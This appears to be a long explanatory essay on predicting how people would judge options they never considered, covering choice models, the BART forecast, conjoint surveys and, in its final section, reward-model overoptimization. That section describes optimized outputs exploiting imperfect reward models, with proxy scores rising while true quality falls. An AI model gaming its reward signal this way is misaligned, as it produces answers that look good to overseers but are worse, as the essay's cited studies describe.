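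B3 was far worse, with a regret of almost 25 in one trial. In the researchers' illustration, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the person chose from a set that includes this route and several shorter, safer ones, but not the even worse route the person turned down. Because the demonstrated route is the worst in that set, the robot concludes that the person wants to walk a long way through lava, when the person actually wants to avoid doing so.

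In B2, the robot's menu includes everything on the person's menu. If the person had at least two options, the robot's menu therefore contains at least one option worse than the chosen one, which usually keeps the robot from getting the person's tastes backwards. The peanut shopper had only one option, so the robot gets their tastes backwards even though this is a B2 mistake. Real shoppers sometimes consider only one option too. In one of the studies that Hauser and Wernerfelt use, about 7% of people considered a single laundry detergent.

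The menus in these trials were random, but real people overlook options for reasons. Freedman and colleagues therefore ran a fifth grid with a simulated person who takes "goal" to mean the end of the route, and so considers only routes that finish there. The best route in this grid avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so the person misses it and demonstrates a long route that crosses some lava. The robot assumes that the person considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and the robot's regret is 0.666. Residents might similarly overlook a permit scheme if they take "traffic policy" to mean building things.

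The paper suggests that robots should err towards assuming a large menu, because this makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That seems reasonable when the person's menu probably included the best option. If nobody has thought of the best option, A2 is impossible, and assuming a large menu leads to B2, which is milder than B3 but still harmful on average. No resident considered a plan that the AI has just invented, so the AI doesn't have to guess and should leave the plan off the menu when it interprets old votes. Options like staggered school hours are harder, because some residents may have considered and dismissed them while others never thought of them.

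Sometimes a person's own plan shows what they thought was possible. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), someone asks a household robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, and if it ignored the plan, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Instead, it can work out what outcome the person expected, including good tea and a ladder by the cupboard, and ask which parts they care about. Similarly, a resident who demands a wider road probably expects a faster drive to work, and an AI can ask whether they want anything else from the road.

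### Inferring attention from choices

Choices alone cannot show which options people considered. Someone who always votes for buses may love buses or may never have thought of anything else. If an analyst can assume that a voter ignored every other option, the voting record is compatible with any preferences.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) avoids this problem by assuming that removing an option a person does not consider leaves the set of options they do consider unchanged. This holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, since removing an item from the second page changes nothing on the first.

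Suppose a commuter takes the bus when a bus, a tram and hire bikes are all available. The tram then closes, and the commuter switches to a hire bike even though the bus still runs. (Perhaps they use whichever travel app lists the most services, and the closure changed which app that is.) Losing the tram changed their choice, so it must have changed which options they considered. Under the assumption, this could happen only if they had been considering the tram. They chose the bus while considering the tram, so they prefer the bus to the tram.

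This inference works only when someone's choices shift in this odd way, because a person who chooses consistently could always have been ignoring everything except the option they chose. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the method to data from a laboratory experiment and recovered no preferences for 63% of the participants. On average, the method revealed one of 45 possible comparisons per person.

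Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that people weigh at least two options before choosing. This let them infer an average of nine comparisons per person, and at least five for everyone. The total was about a third of what an analyst would get by assuming full attention. The added assumption ruled out less than 1% of the participants whose choices had fitted the original method. However, the assumption would be wrong for the peanut shopper.

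*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses prices as another source of evidence. It starts from a symmetry that holds in standard models when people consider every option. In these models, a £1 rise in the price of a bus pass adds as many customers to bike hire as a £1 rise in the price of bike hire adds to buses. Under the random utility formula, with one unit of utility per pound, each effect is the product of the two market shares. If buses have 40% of the market and bikes have 20%, demand shifts at a rate of 8 percentage points per pound in both directions.

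The symmetry can break if prices affect what people look at. Suppose bus users renew their passes automatically and look at bike hire only when the pass gets more expensive. Raising the price of the pass then leads some of them to switch to bikes, but changing the price of bike hire has no effect on people who never look at it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use the size of such asymmetries to calculate how likely people were to consider each option. The working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017), reports that in a laboratory experiment the method recovered both preferences and attention from final choices alone. They also applied it to hotel bookings on Expedia and to drug insurance under Medicare, the American public health programme for older people.

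However, *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that the symmetry can fail even when everyone considers every option. This happens if having an extra pound left over matters more to people when they choose one option than when they choose another. The symmetry can also hold when people overlook many options, as long as prices don't affect which ones they overlook. An analyst therefore has to assume something about how people value money before inferring anything about attention from an asymmetry.

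People can also overlook a feature of an option they are considering. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment that fixed how much each feature was worth to participants, so their true preferences were known. Participants reacted much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them pay much more attention to it, even if they already knew the value. If a town advertises the free permits in its scheme, support might rise for the same reason, and an AI could wrongly conclude that residents had learned something or cared unusually strongly about free permits.

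An analyst can't use any of these methods to find out what people would think of a novel option. People could already use the tram and buy a bus pass, so an analyst can observe what happens when the tram closes or the pass gets more expensive. But nobody in the town has ever been able to buy a driving permit, so there is no closure or price rise to learn from.

### Price changes and attention interventions

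An analyst can answer some questions without knowing which options people considered. One is how much a price change harms or benefits consumers, measured by the payment that would leave each person exactly as well off as before. Bhattacharya and Martin's main result, from November 2026, is that an analyst can use demand data to work out how these payments are distributed across the population, provided that the price change doesn't alter which options each person considers.

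Their example uses the American tax credits for clean vehicles, which ended for cars acquired after September 30, 2025. Suppose buyers can keep their old car, buy an unsubsidised car, or buy one of two subsidised models, the Swift or the Atlas. When the credits end, the Swift costs $3,750 more and the Atlas $7,500 more. The analyst wants to know what share of buyers $5,000 would compensate.

To find out, the analyst looks at what people would choose if everyone had $5,000 more, the Swift cost $3,750 more and the Atlas cost only $5,000 more. At these prices, someone who buys the Atlas is in the same position as before the credits ended. Someone who chooses anything else is in the position they would be in after the credits ended, with an extra $5,000. So $5,000 is enough for the buyers who choose something else, but not for those who choose the Atlas. This holds whichever cars a buyer had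 thought of. Someone who never thought of the Atlas doesn't buy it and loses nothing when its price goes up.

The result weakens if price rises make people drop cars from their lists, as they might when they filter search results by price. If this happens to at most 10% of buyers, the data still show that at least 90% need no more than $7,500, the largest price rise. But the average loss could be any size, because the other buyers may have dropped a car they valued enormously, and their purchases would be the same however much they valued it.

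Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, reaches a similar conclusion about price changes in a more restrictive model, and then turns to attention interventions, which draw people's attention to an option they had not considered. Unless the option's share of choices comes close to 100% at some price, the average gain from making everyone consider it could be zero or any positive number, whatever the exact shares in the data.

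Past choices don't show how much people would value an option they had never considered, because those choices would have been the same whatever that value was. The town's old votes were uninformative about permits for the same reason.

Choice shares are little more informative. If everyone considered an option that has never received more than 30% of choices at any recorded price, its share could rise by anywhere from 0 to 70 percentage points. The share of an option that nobody has ever chosen could end up anywhere from 0% to 100%.

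Proposing a novel option is a pure attention intervention. When the AI describes the permit scheme, it brings up an option that none of the residents had thought of, without changing the price of anything they were already weighing. Allen compares attention interventions to valuing a new good, which always requires extra assumptions. Bhattacharya and Martin reach the same limit when they extend their method to new products, noting that demand before a product's arrival contains "no information about the attractiveness of options that nobody could consider."

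Once the product arrives, we can estimate how much people value it. The share of people who value access at £3 or more is the share who would still choose the product if its price rose by £3. A town could learn the value of bike hire this way after a hire firm opened, but this doesn't help an AI that has to advise on whether to invite the firm.

For a public scheme, the uncertainty is even wider than Allen's range suggests. The gain can't be negative in Allen's model because a shopper who notices an unwanted product doesn't have to buy it. But once the town adopts the permit scheme, residents who hate it can't opt out, so their past choices put no limit on how much they would lose, either.

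Allen lists some evidence and assumptions that could narrow the range. Analysts could observe people choosing from different menus, or find something that affects attention without affecting preferences, as some researchers assume advertising does. They could also assume that whether someone notices an option is unrelated to how much they would like it, so that people who noticed it are representative of those who didn't. That assumption might help with staggered school hours if a few parents had already thought of them. It can't help with the permits, because nobody in the town has noticed them yet. With no sample to generalise from, the AI would have to predict residents' views from the scheme's features.

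### Shortlists written by language models

A shopper's list used to depend mostly on memory, advertising, shelves and search results. People now also ask language models what to buy, and the models reply with a few names. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls these names a "generated set". A shop chooses from its stock and a search engine ranks existing pages, but a language model can write its list without using a catalogue.

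The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands in each of five categories, with web search switched off. They repeated each request 40 times per model, for a total of 1,200 lists. Every list of cordless drills contained the same five brands, including DeWalt and Bosch, and none included Craftsman or Black+Decker, two long-established brands. No list of hiking jackets included L.L.Bean. A brand's fame explained little of this. For example, the models almost never suggested Disney Cruise Line, one of the best-known cruise brands. The strongest predictor of whether the models named a brand was how often people searched for it online, although the data don't establish whether searches influence the models or whether both reflect something else.

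The researchers then described shoppers' needs in more detail. One request came from someone who watches tutorials and spends weekends building things, the sort of customer Craftsman aims for. Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of 240 lists for such shoppers. L.L.Bean appeared in only 5.4% of lists after similar requests for jackets. When the requests used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean. The models had evidently encountered the brands in training, but they often didn't name them in response to an ordinary request. Few shoppers would know the marketing language unless they had already come across the brand.

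These were only two brands, and a model with web search might well list others. But if many people get the same five suggestions, their purchases will reflect those suggestions as well as their tastes. An AI that learned from these purchases could make the peanut mistake on a large scale. Nobody who relied on the lists would have bought a Craftsman drill, and the AI might take this as evidence that people dislike the brand. The same could happen if the town's residents asked a chatbot how to cut traffic and voted on its five suggestions. Their votes could then look like a lack of interest in a sixth.

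Unlike an economist studying supermarket receipts, an AI that writes the shortlist can keep a record of what it showed to whom. The record doesn't establish what people considered, since they may read only the first name or already have others in mind, but it does prevent an option the AI never mentioned from being counted as a suggestion that people rejected. The AI could also vary its lists at random, so that some people see options it would normally leave out. This would supply the variation in menus that Allen mentions, but it would sometimes show people things they have no use for.

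## Can endorsement be predicted from an option's features?

Nobody in the town has ever bought a driving permit, but every commuter has traded time against money. They have walked from a cheaper car park, say, or paid more for a faster train. An analyst can therefore describe the permit scheme by features that people have already traded off, estimate how much each feature matters to them, and add up the results:

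$$u(a) = w_1x_1(a) + w_2x_2(a) + \dots + w_kx_k(a)$$

Here x₁(a) is the amount of the first feature, such as minutes saved, that option a has, and w₁ is the weight a person gives to each unit of that feature. The other terms are defined the same way for the other features.

Suppose the past choices of Ruth, the home-care nurse, imply that she values each minute off her drive at 0.12 units and each pound a week at 0.2 units. Permits would save her 15 minutes and cost her £4 a week, so the scheme scores 1.8 − 0.8 = +1 compared with leaving the roads as they are. The analyst predicts that she would prefer the scheme, although nobody has mentioned it to her. This prediction assumes that a minute or a pound matters as much to her under permits as it did in her past choices.

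### The BART forecast

The method's most famous success is the BART forecast by McFadden's team. Planners in 1970 mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with journey time. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) explains that planners could hardly get a relevant answer about a new rail line from these models. The team modelled individual travellers instead. They surveyed people in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when BART was running.

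*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes one of the project's models, which used the choices of 771 workers before BART opened. They could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. From their choices, the forecasters estimated how much weight workers gave to cost and to each minute of walking, waiting or riding. Ten extra minutes of walking per round trip were about as bad as losing 24 minutes' pay, and roughly halved the odds that someone would travel that way. The forecasters then described BART by the same features and added it to the set of options.

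McFadden gives these shares of journeys to work:

| Way of travelling | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden attributes the official forecast of about 15% to loose gravity-model calculations "with a dollop of BART boosterism". BART's own passenger forecast was also too high, at about double the actual number. Melvin Webber, who worked on the Berkeley studies of BART's effects, recalls in ACCESS Magazine that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

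McFadden admitted that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, and Train's figures show how badly it overestimated walking. The model predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to a station and take BART, but only 0.6% did, or four people in the sample. It predicted that 12.3% would use BART overall, and 6.8% did.

Train then removed the option of walking to BART, dropped those four people from the sample, and recalculated the shares. If we add together the shares for the different ways of reaching a bus or a train, the new figures match all eight in McFadden's table. So the famous 6.3% prediction seems to leave out the option that the model got most wrong, and nobody could have known to leave it out before the trains ran. The full prediction, 12.3%, was closer to the official forecast than to the actual share.

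The model still did well on the rest of BART, even though nobody in the original data had been able to use the service. With the walking option removed, it predicted that 5.3% of workers would drive to a station and take the train, and 5.2% did. But its prediction for the walking option was wrong by a factor of twelve, and the forecasters had no obvious way to tell in advance which prediction would be accurate.

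### Red buses and blue buses

The forecasters could add BART to the menu because of a convenient property of the random utility formula. If we divide one option's probability by another's, everything else on the menu cancels out:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \exp\big(\beta(u(a)-u(b))\big)$$

The ratio of drivers to bus passengers therefore stays the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Train writes that forecasting with the larger menu would have been impossible without it.

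The same property can produce absurd forecasts. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. All three options have the same utility, so the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. But commuters don't care what colour the bus is, so the drivers have no reason to stop driving and the bus passengers will split between the two buses. The correct forecast is 50% by car and 25% on each bus.

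This matters more when an AI writes the options, because it can easily produce many variants of the same idea. If it compares one bus plan with ten nearly identical permit schemes, each as attractive as the bus plan, the formula predicts that 91% of residents will choose a permit scheme. With only one permit scheme, the formula would predict 50%.

The usual fix is to model the choice in two steps. In one version that Train tested, people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, judging public transport by the service they would be most likely to use. Those who choose public transport then pick a particular service. This model correctly predicts that a second identical bus attracts no extra passengers.

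This two-step version did little to improve the BART forecast, though. It overpredicted the use of public transport by 35%, compared with 37% for the original model and 22% for another version. Train concludes that the independence property was not the main cause of the error, although it may have contributed.

Someone using a two-step model also has to decide which options belong together. A red bus is obviously like a blue bus, but permits could be grouped with the peak-hour charge, because both put a price on driving, or with rationing, because both limit the amount of driving. If residents see permits as another kind of charge, permits will mostly take support from the peak-hour charge. If they see permits as rationing, permits may take support from another option, or there may be none to take. The BART forecasters faced a similar problem with influences on people's choices that their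 data didn't measure. They assumed that driving to BART was like driving to a bus, and walking to BART like walking to a bus.

### A feature nobody has traded off

That last comparison seems to have been one of the main sources of error. Train fitted a new model to people's choices after BART opened and found that something outside the listed features made them less willing to walk to BART than to a bus. If no earlier way of travelling had this drawback, no amount of data from before BART could have shown how much it mattered.

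Train also checked whether people valued familiar features differently on BART. BART's trains were more comfortable than buses, passengers usually waited indoors, and many stations stood among car parks that were unpleasant to walk through. Any of these could have changed how much people minded a minute of riding, waiting or walking, but the tests found no significant differences. Some of the remaining errors probably came from bad data, because the simulation behind the forecast had underestimated how long walks to the bus were. Train calls these conclusions tentative, and the paper doesn't identify the unexplained drawback.

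In the permit scheme, one unfamiliar feature is the nightly price check. Ruth has never had a commute whose price could change overnight, so her past choices don't show how much she would mind. The analyst could admit this by treating the missing weight as a random number W, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean of 0 expresses that the analyst doesn't know whether she would like or dislike the feature. If W follows a normal distribution, the chance that the scheme's total is still positive is

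$$P(1 + W > 0) = P\left(Z > -\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.69$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. The known features alone say yes, but there is a 31% chance that the full answer is no. The known features would have to add up to about +3.3, rather than +1, before the analyst could be 95% sure of a yes.

An analyst who leaves the price check out of the model is assuming that its weight is exactly zero, which is how the analyst gets from 69% to certainty. Inverse reward design, a method from robotics, avoids this assumption by allowing for many possible weights on features that the robot's designers never considered.

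The 69% depends on numbers the analyst more or less had to make up. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it would be 98%, and with a standard deviation of 10, 54%. The mean is also questionable. Most of the new considerations the Delft participants raised about tradable credits, such as hassle and speculators, counted against the scheme. If the analyst inferred from this that unfamiliar features of road pricing tend to be unwelcome and set the mean to −1, the chance of a positive total would fall to 50%.

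It also matters whether the unknown weight on the price check differs between residents or is the same for all of them. Suppose every resident scores the known features at +1 and has an independent weight for the price check. Then about 69% of a large town would favour permits, and the scheme would almost certainly win a vote. If all residents instead share one weight, which the analyst doesn't know because the price check could prove trivial for everyone or maddening for everyone, there is a 31% chance that the whole town would oppose the scheme. An AI that reports "69%" to the council should make clear whether it means the share of residents in favour or the chance that the whole town is in favour.

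People may weigh even a familiar feature, such as cost, differently in a new option. McFadden points out that drivers are more sensitive to what they pay out of pocket, such as parking charges, than to indirect costs such as the falling value of their car. A permit price that Ruth looks up every night may therefore bother her more than the same amount spent on wear and tear. An analyst who used people's choice of car to estimate how much they mind spending a pound would then underestimate how much Ruth minds paying for permits.

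Adding up the features also assumes that each one matters by the same amount whatever the others are. Residents may not mind free permits or reselling in general, but still object to people reselling permits that the town gave them for free. Some objections also can't be outweighed. If residents believe that no scheme may price a care worker out of an unavoidable journey, saving everyone else another five minutes won't make up for it.

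### Asking people about the missing feature

If past choices can't supply a weight, researchers can use conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between hypothetical options. In choice-based conjoint, the most common form, the researcher invents products with different combinations of features and asks people which they would buy. The random utility model then turns the answers into weights, as it does with real choices. Because the products are invented, they can have features that nobody has ever been able to buy.

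Meeran, Jahanbin and colleagues did this for mobile phones, laptops, televisions and fan heaters in *When do changes in consumer preferences make forecasts from choice-based conjoint models unreliable?* (2017). For phones, they varied the brand, price, camera, memory, screen, battery life and weight. There were far too many combinations to show anyone, so they selected 32 that still let them separate the effects of the features. Participants saw four of these phones at a time and could choose one or none.

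The weights show which features can make up for which. In the first round of the survey, a price under £150 instead of over £500 added 1.02 to a phone's score, and a battery life under 8 hours instead of over 15 subtracted 1.18. The odds of someone choosing a cheap phone with a poor battery were therefore about 85% of the odds for an otherwise identical expensive phone with a good battery. The researchers then added up the weights for the features of six phones on sale in January 2015, including the iPhone 6 Plus, to estimate how likely people were to buy each one.

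The town could do the same with permits by offering residents pairs of schemes that differ in minutes saved, weekly cost, whether the price floats, and whether people may resell what they don't use, along with the option of leaving the roads alone. If residents would pay up to £2 a week more for a fixed price, a floating price lowers a scheme's value to them by as much as an extra £2 a week would, which is 0.4 units at Ruth's weight for money. The analyst can then replace the made-up standard deviation of 2 with an estimate.

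But residents have to understand a floating price before their choices can show what they think of it. Krieger, Green and colleagues (2003), in *Consumer evaluations of "really new" services*, used conjoint analysis for TrafficPulse, a subscription service that would send drivers continuous updates on jams, travel times and alternative routes. The service was new enough in 2003 that the researchers had to teach people its advantages and disadvantages while measuring what they thought of it. An AI that describes the permits to residents would have to do both too, and stressing the shorter drives might produce different weights from stressing the price checks.

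People may also be unsure of their own answers. Steve Hoeffler, a marketing researcher, reported in 2003 that people were less certain about how useful a really new product would be to them than about the usefulness of an improved version of a familiar one. Some researchers try to reduce this uncertainty by showing people multimedia previews of the product, while others ask language models instead of people.

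### Weights that change after the survey

Meeran and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the weights stay stable over time. They gave the same people the survey in March, June and September 2014, and 161 of the 327 who started completed all three rounds.

The weight of a low phone price changed little, from 1.02 in March to 1.14 in September, but the weight of the brand grew a lot. An Apple phone had about 2.2 times the odds of being chosen as an otherwise identical generic phone in March, 4.3 times in June and 5.6 times in September. Forecasts for particular phones therefore depended heavily on which month's answers the researchers used. Forecasts for laptops depended somewhat less on the month, and those for televisions and fan heaters less still.

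There were no sales figures to compare the forecasts with, so the researchers treated the September answers as the truth and measured how far the earlier forecasts were from them. The study therefore shows that people's answers were unstable, but not how far a forecast would have been from actual sales. Some of the change may have come from people getting tired of the questions or better at answering them. But a town that surveyed its residents in March and voted in September should probably expect similar changes. The value of a minute might stay roughly the same while the scheme's reputation, perhaps the closest thing it has to a brand, changed with coverage in the local paper.

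Tying the weights to people's actual behavior can make them more reliable. Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan (2019), in *Product Launches with New Attributes*, combined conjoint answers with a long record of purchases by a random sample of the target population. Linking the two let them estimate preferences for features not yet on the market, and it made the conjoint predictions of real purchases made months later more accurate.

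The town's data on car parks, bus tickets and bike hire resemble a purchase record. They could be used to correct residents' survey answers about time and money, since someone who says they would happily cycle may have driven every day for ten years. No such record exists for the price check, so its weight would still have to be estimated from what residents said about it. Another limitation is that the combined method predicts purchases, while a resident's vote on a scheme that binds the whole town may depend on things that never affect what they buy.

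### Beliefs and values when awareness grows

Conjoint analysis measures the weight people give a new feature once they know about it. Economists have also asked, more abstractly, how a person's beliefs and values should change when they become aware of something new, and how much of that change an observer could predict beforehand.

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, learning only rules out possibilities. If Ruth hears that the bridge is closed, she drops every possibility in which she crosses it and raises the probabilities of the rest proportionally. This updating never adds a possibility she had not already conceived of.

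*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the reverse of this process. When someone discovers a new possibility, it takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose Ruth thinks her drive under permits has a 60% chance of being quick and a 40% chance of being slow. A neighbour then points out that permits might sell out on a busy morning, which had never occurred to her. If she gives this a probability of 20%, the others fall to 48% and 32%. If she gives it 50%, they fall to 30% and 20%. A quick drive remains one and a half times as likely as a slow one in both cases.

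Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the theory is "silent" about whether the new possibility should get 20% or 50%. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either. In both cases, an observer can work out the probabilities from the person's choices. This is a fair defence of a theory about how people reason, but it doesn't help an AI that needs a prediction before anyone has told Ruth about the permits, because she hasn't yet made the choices that would reveal her new probabilities.

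Similarly, Ruth's utilities for the outcomes she already knew about don't change in the theory, and the utility of a new outcome can be anything. If a quick drive is worth 10 to her and a slow one 0, the scheme had an expected value of 6 before the neighbour spoke. With a 20% chance of being stranded, the expected value becomes 4.8 + 0.2v, where v is the utility of being stranded. If being stranded is as bad as a slow drive, the scheme is still worth 4.8. If v is −30, because a patient is waiting for her, the scheme is worth −1.2.

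Karni and Vierø distinguish between discovering a new action and discovering a new consequence. The invention of option trading gave people a new way to make and lose money, but they already knew what both were like. Syphilis, by contrast, was a consequence of sex that Europeans had not known before. In their theory, people's utilities carry over completely to a new action with familiar consequences, so an observer only has to find out how likely each consequence is.

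This explains fairly precisely when adding up features should work. If permits only changed how many minutes and pounds Ruth spends on her commute, they would be like option trading, and an AI that knew her old trade-offs would only need a good traffic simulation. To the extent that permits bring consequences she has never experienced or thought about, no amount of information about her old trade-offs is enough.

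Both conclusions assume that becoming aware of something new doesn't change how people compare the options they already knew. Karni and Vierø adopt this as an axiom, but people may not always satisfy it. A driver who learns that a place on the road at eight o'clock could sell for £4 may start to think differently about the free roads they have always used, and about the neighbours who use them most.

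People can also suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give the example of two drugs for the same condition. One has been used for some time, while the other was just approved and did better in tests. Either might have long-term side effects that nobody has foreseen. They add an outcome to the model that means "none of the above" and assign it a utility, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting.

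Two residents could therefore agree about every feature of the permit scheme and still vote differently, because one of them expects any effects the council hasn't foreseen to be bad. An AI might estimate this attitude from how each resident reacted to earlier novelties, such as whether they joined the bike-hire scheme in its first month or waited a year. This is one of the few things past choices could reveal about how someone would respond to an option nobody has imagined, although a person who is relaxed about a new kind of bicycle may still be wary of a new kind of market.

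Explaining the scheme more fully won't necessarily calm the resident who fears the unknown. In Karni and Vierø's model, a discovery can make people feel that less remains to be discovered, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth. It can also make them feel that more remains, as when the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had known to ask. The Delft participants became more negative about credits the longer they talked. Perhaps they were only adding up the drawbacks, but each new one may also have made them wonder how many more there were.

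## Why do reward models misjudge proposals unlike their training data?

An analyst who adds up features by hand can see that the weight on the nightly price check is missing. A reward model derives its own features from the text of each plan, so its score doesn't show that anything is missing.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Training a reward model means making the raters' choices as probable as possible. The usual way to do this, as *RewardUQ* (2026) sets it out, is to minimise a quantity called the loss. Suppose a resident compares two traffic plans. If r⁺ is the model's score for the plan the resident preferred and r⁻ is its score for the other plan, the loss for that pair is

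$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r^+-r^-))}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the random utility formula gives to the resident's actual choice. If the preferred plan is one point ahead, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it is one point behind, they are 27% and 1.31. The training program goes through the pairs and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss.

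Like the town's votes, these comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Training also constrains those differences only between the kinds of plans residents compared.

A very simple reward model might score each plan as a weighted sum of two features, the minutes the plan saves and whether its price changes overnight. None of the road and bus plans has a price that changes overnight, so the second feature is zero for both plans in every pair and its weight doesn't affect their scores. A weight of −5 fits the residents' judgements exactly as well as +5. Changing the weight never lowers the loss, so training leaves it at its starting value, which is often random. Yet this weight could determine whether permits score above every bus plan or below all of them.

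Real reward models are large neural networks whose features overlap, so training on bus plans does change the score for the permit plan, but only through whatever their texts happen to share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may reward length everywhere, even far beyond the point where extra words help. Similarly, if residents usually preferred the more detailed of two bus plans, the permit plan might score well because its description is forty pages long.

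### What a high score is worth

Even if a reward model has no bias for or against unfamiliar plans and makes only random errors, its highest scores will still be too high on average, because a plan can reach the top by being good, by being overrated by chance, or both.

Let a proposal's true quality be how strongly residents would approve of it. Across all proposals, quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the true quality plus an independent error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues use a formula that, in this case, becomes

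$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

If σ is 1, a proposal that scores 4 has an expected quality of 4 × 1/2 = 2. If σ is 2, the same score implies an expected quality of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. The error is likely to be larger for less familiar proposals, so a high score is weaker evidence that they are good.

Suppose σ is 1 for bus plans and 2 for permit schemes. A bus plan that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, which is higher than that of a permit scheme that scores 4. The chance that a plan scoring 4 is actually worse than average is about 0.2% for a bus plan and 19% for a permit scheme.

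An AI that searches for high-scoring plans will also find mostly unfamiliar ones. If it draws up equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar plans, and the two groups are equally good on average, about 3.7% of the unfamiliar plans will score above 4, compared with 0.23% of the familiar ones. Unfamiliar plans will outnumber familiar ones above that score by about 16 to 1, only because their scores are less accurate.

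With errors of this kind, though, a higher score is always at least slight evidence that a plan of a given sort is better. Gao and colleagues point out that true quality could then never fall as the score rose, so when it does fall, there must be another cause. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the outcome depends on the shape of the errors. They assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit, and consider an AI that generates more and more candidates and always picks the one with the highest score.

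| Errors in the score | Expected quality of the winner as the number of candidates grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors are more common still) | Rises, then falls back to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but most variable for the worst candidates | Can end below that of a random pick |

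With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence that the proposal is good. The last row shows a worse case, in which bad candidates get the most extreme scores, both high and low, and so dominate the top of the list. This could happen to an AI that invents its own traffic plans if its worst plans are also its strangest.

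### What happens when an AI searches for high scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the AI writes N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, and with 512 it almost always does. Developers usually test reward models by their average accuracy over many ordinary comparisons. A fault that affects only the top 1% of scores would barely change that average, but it could spoil most of the answers the AI returns.

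Developers can also train the AI itself to produce answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the difficulty as a shift in distribution. People compared answers from the original AI, but training changes the AI, and the more strongly training optimizes for the score, the more the AI's answers may differ from any that people compared.

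In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when answers are optimized against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a language model. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

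For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures how far selection has moved the AI's answers from its usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the damage builds up. The gold score peaks when d is α/2β, and the improvement is gone by α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mostly to the reward models misjudging answers unlike their training data.

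Larger reward models did less damage, and more comparisons generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the effect of more data, so the town couldn't tell from their results how many ratings it needs.

More recent tests show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the reward model could choose from all 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

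For example, in one of the maths problems, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond's load and David's is 100 pounds. The answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 works through the problem in neat numbered steps, but it halves David's load instead of Sarah's and gets 50. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks this careful but is wrong.

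Yang, Guo and colleagues found something similar in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the score came from a checklist. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a much stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak.

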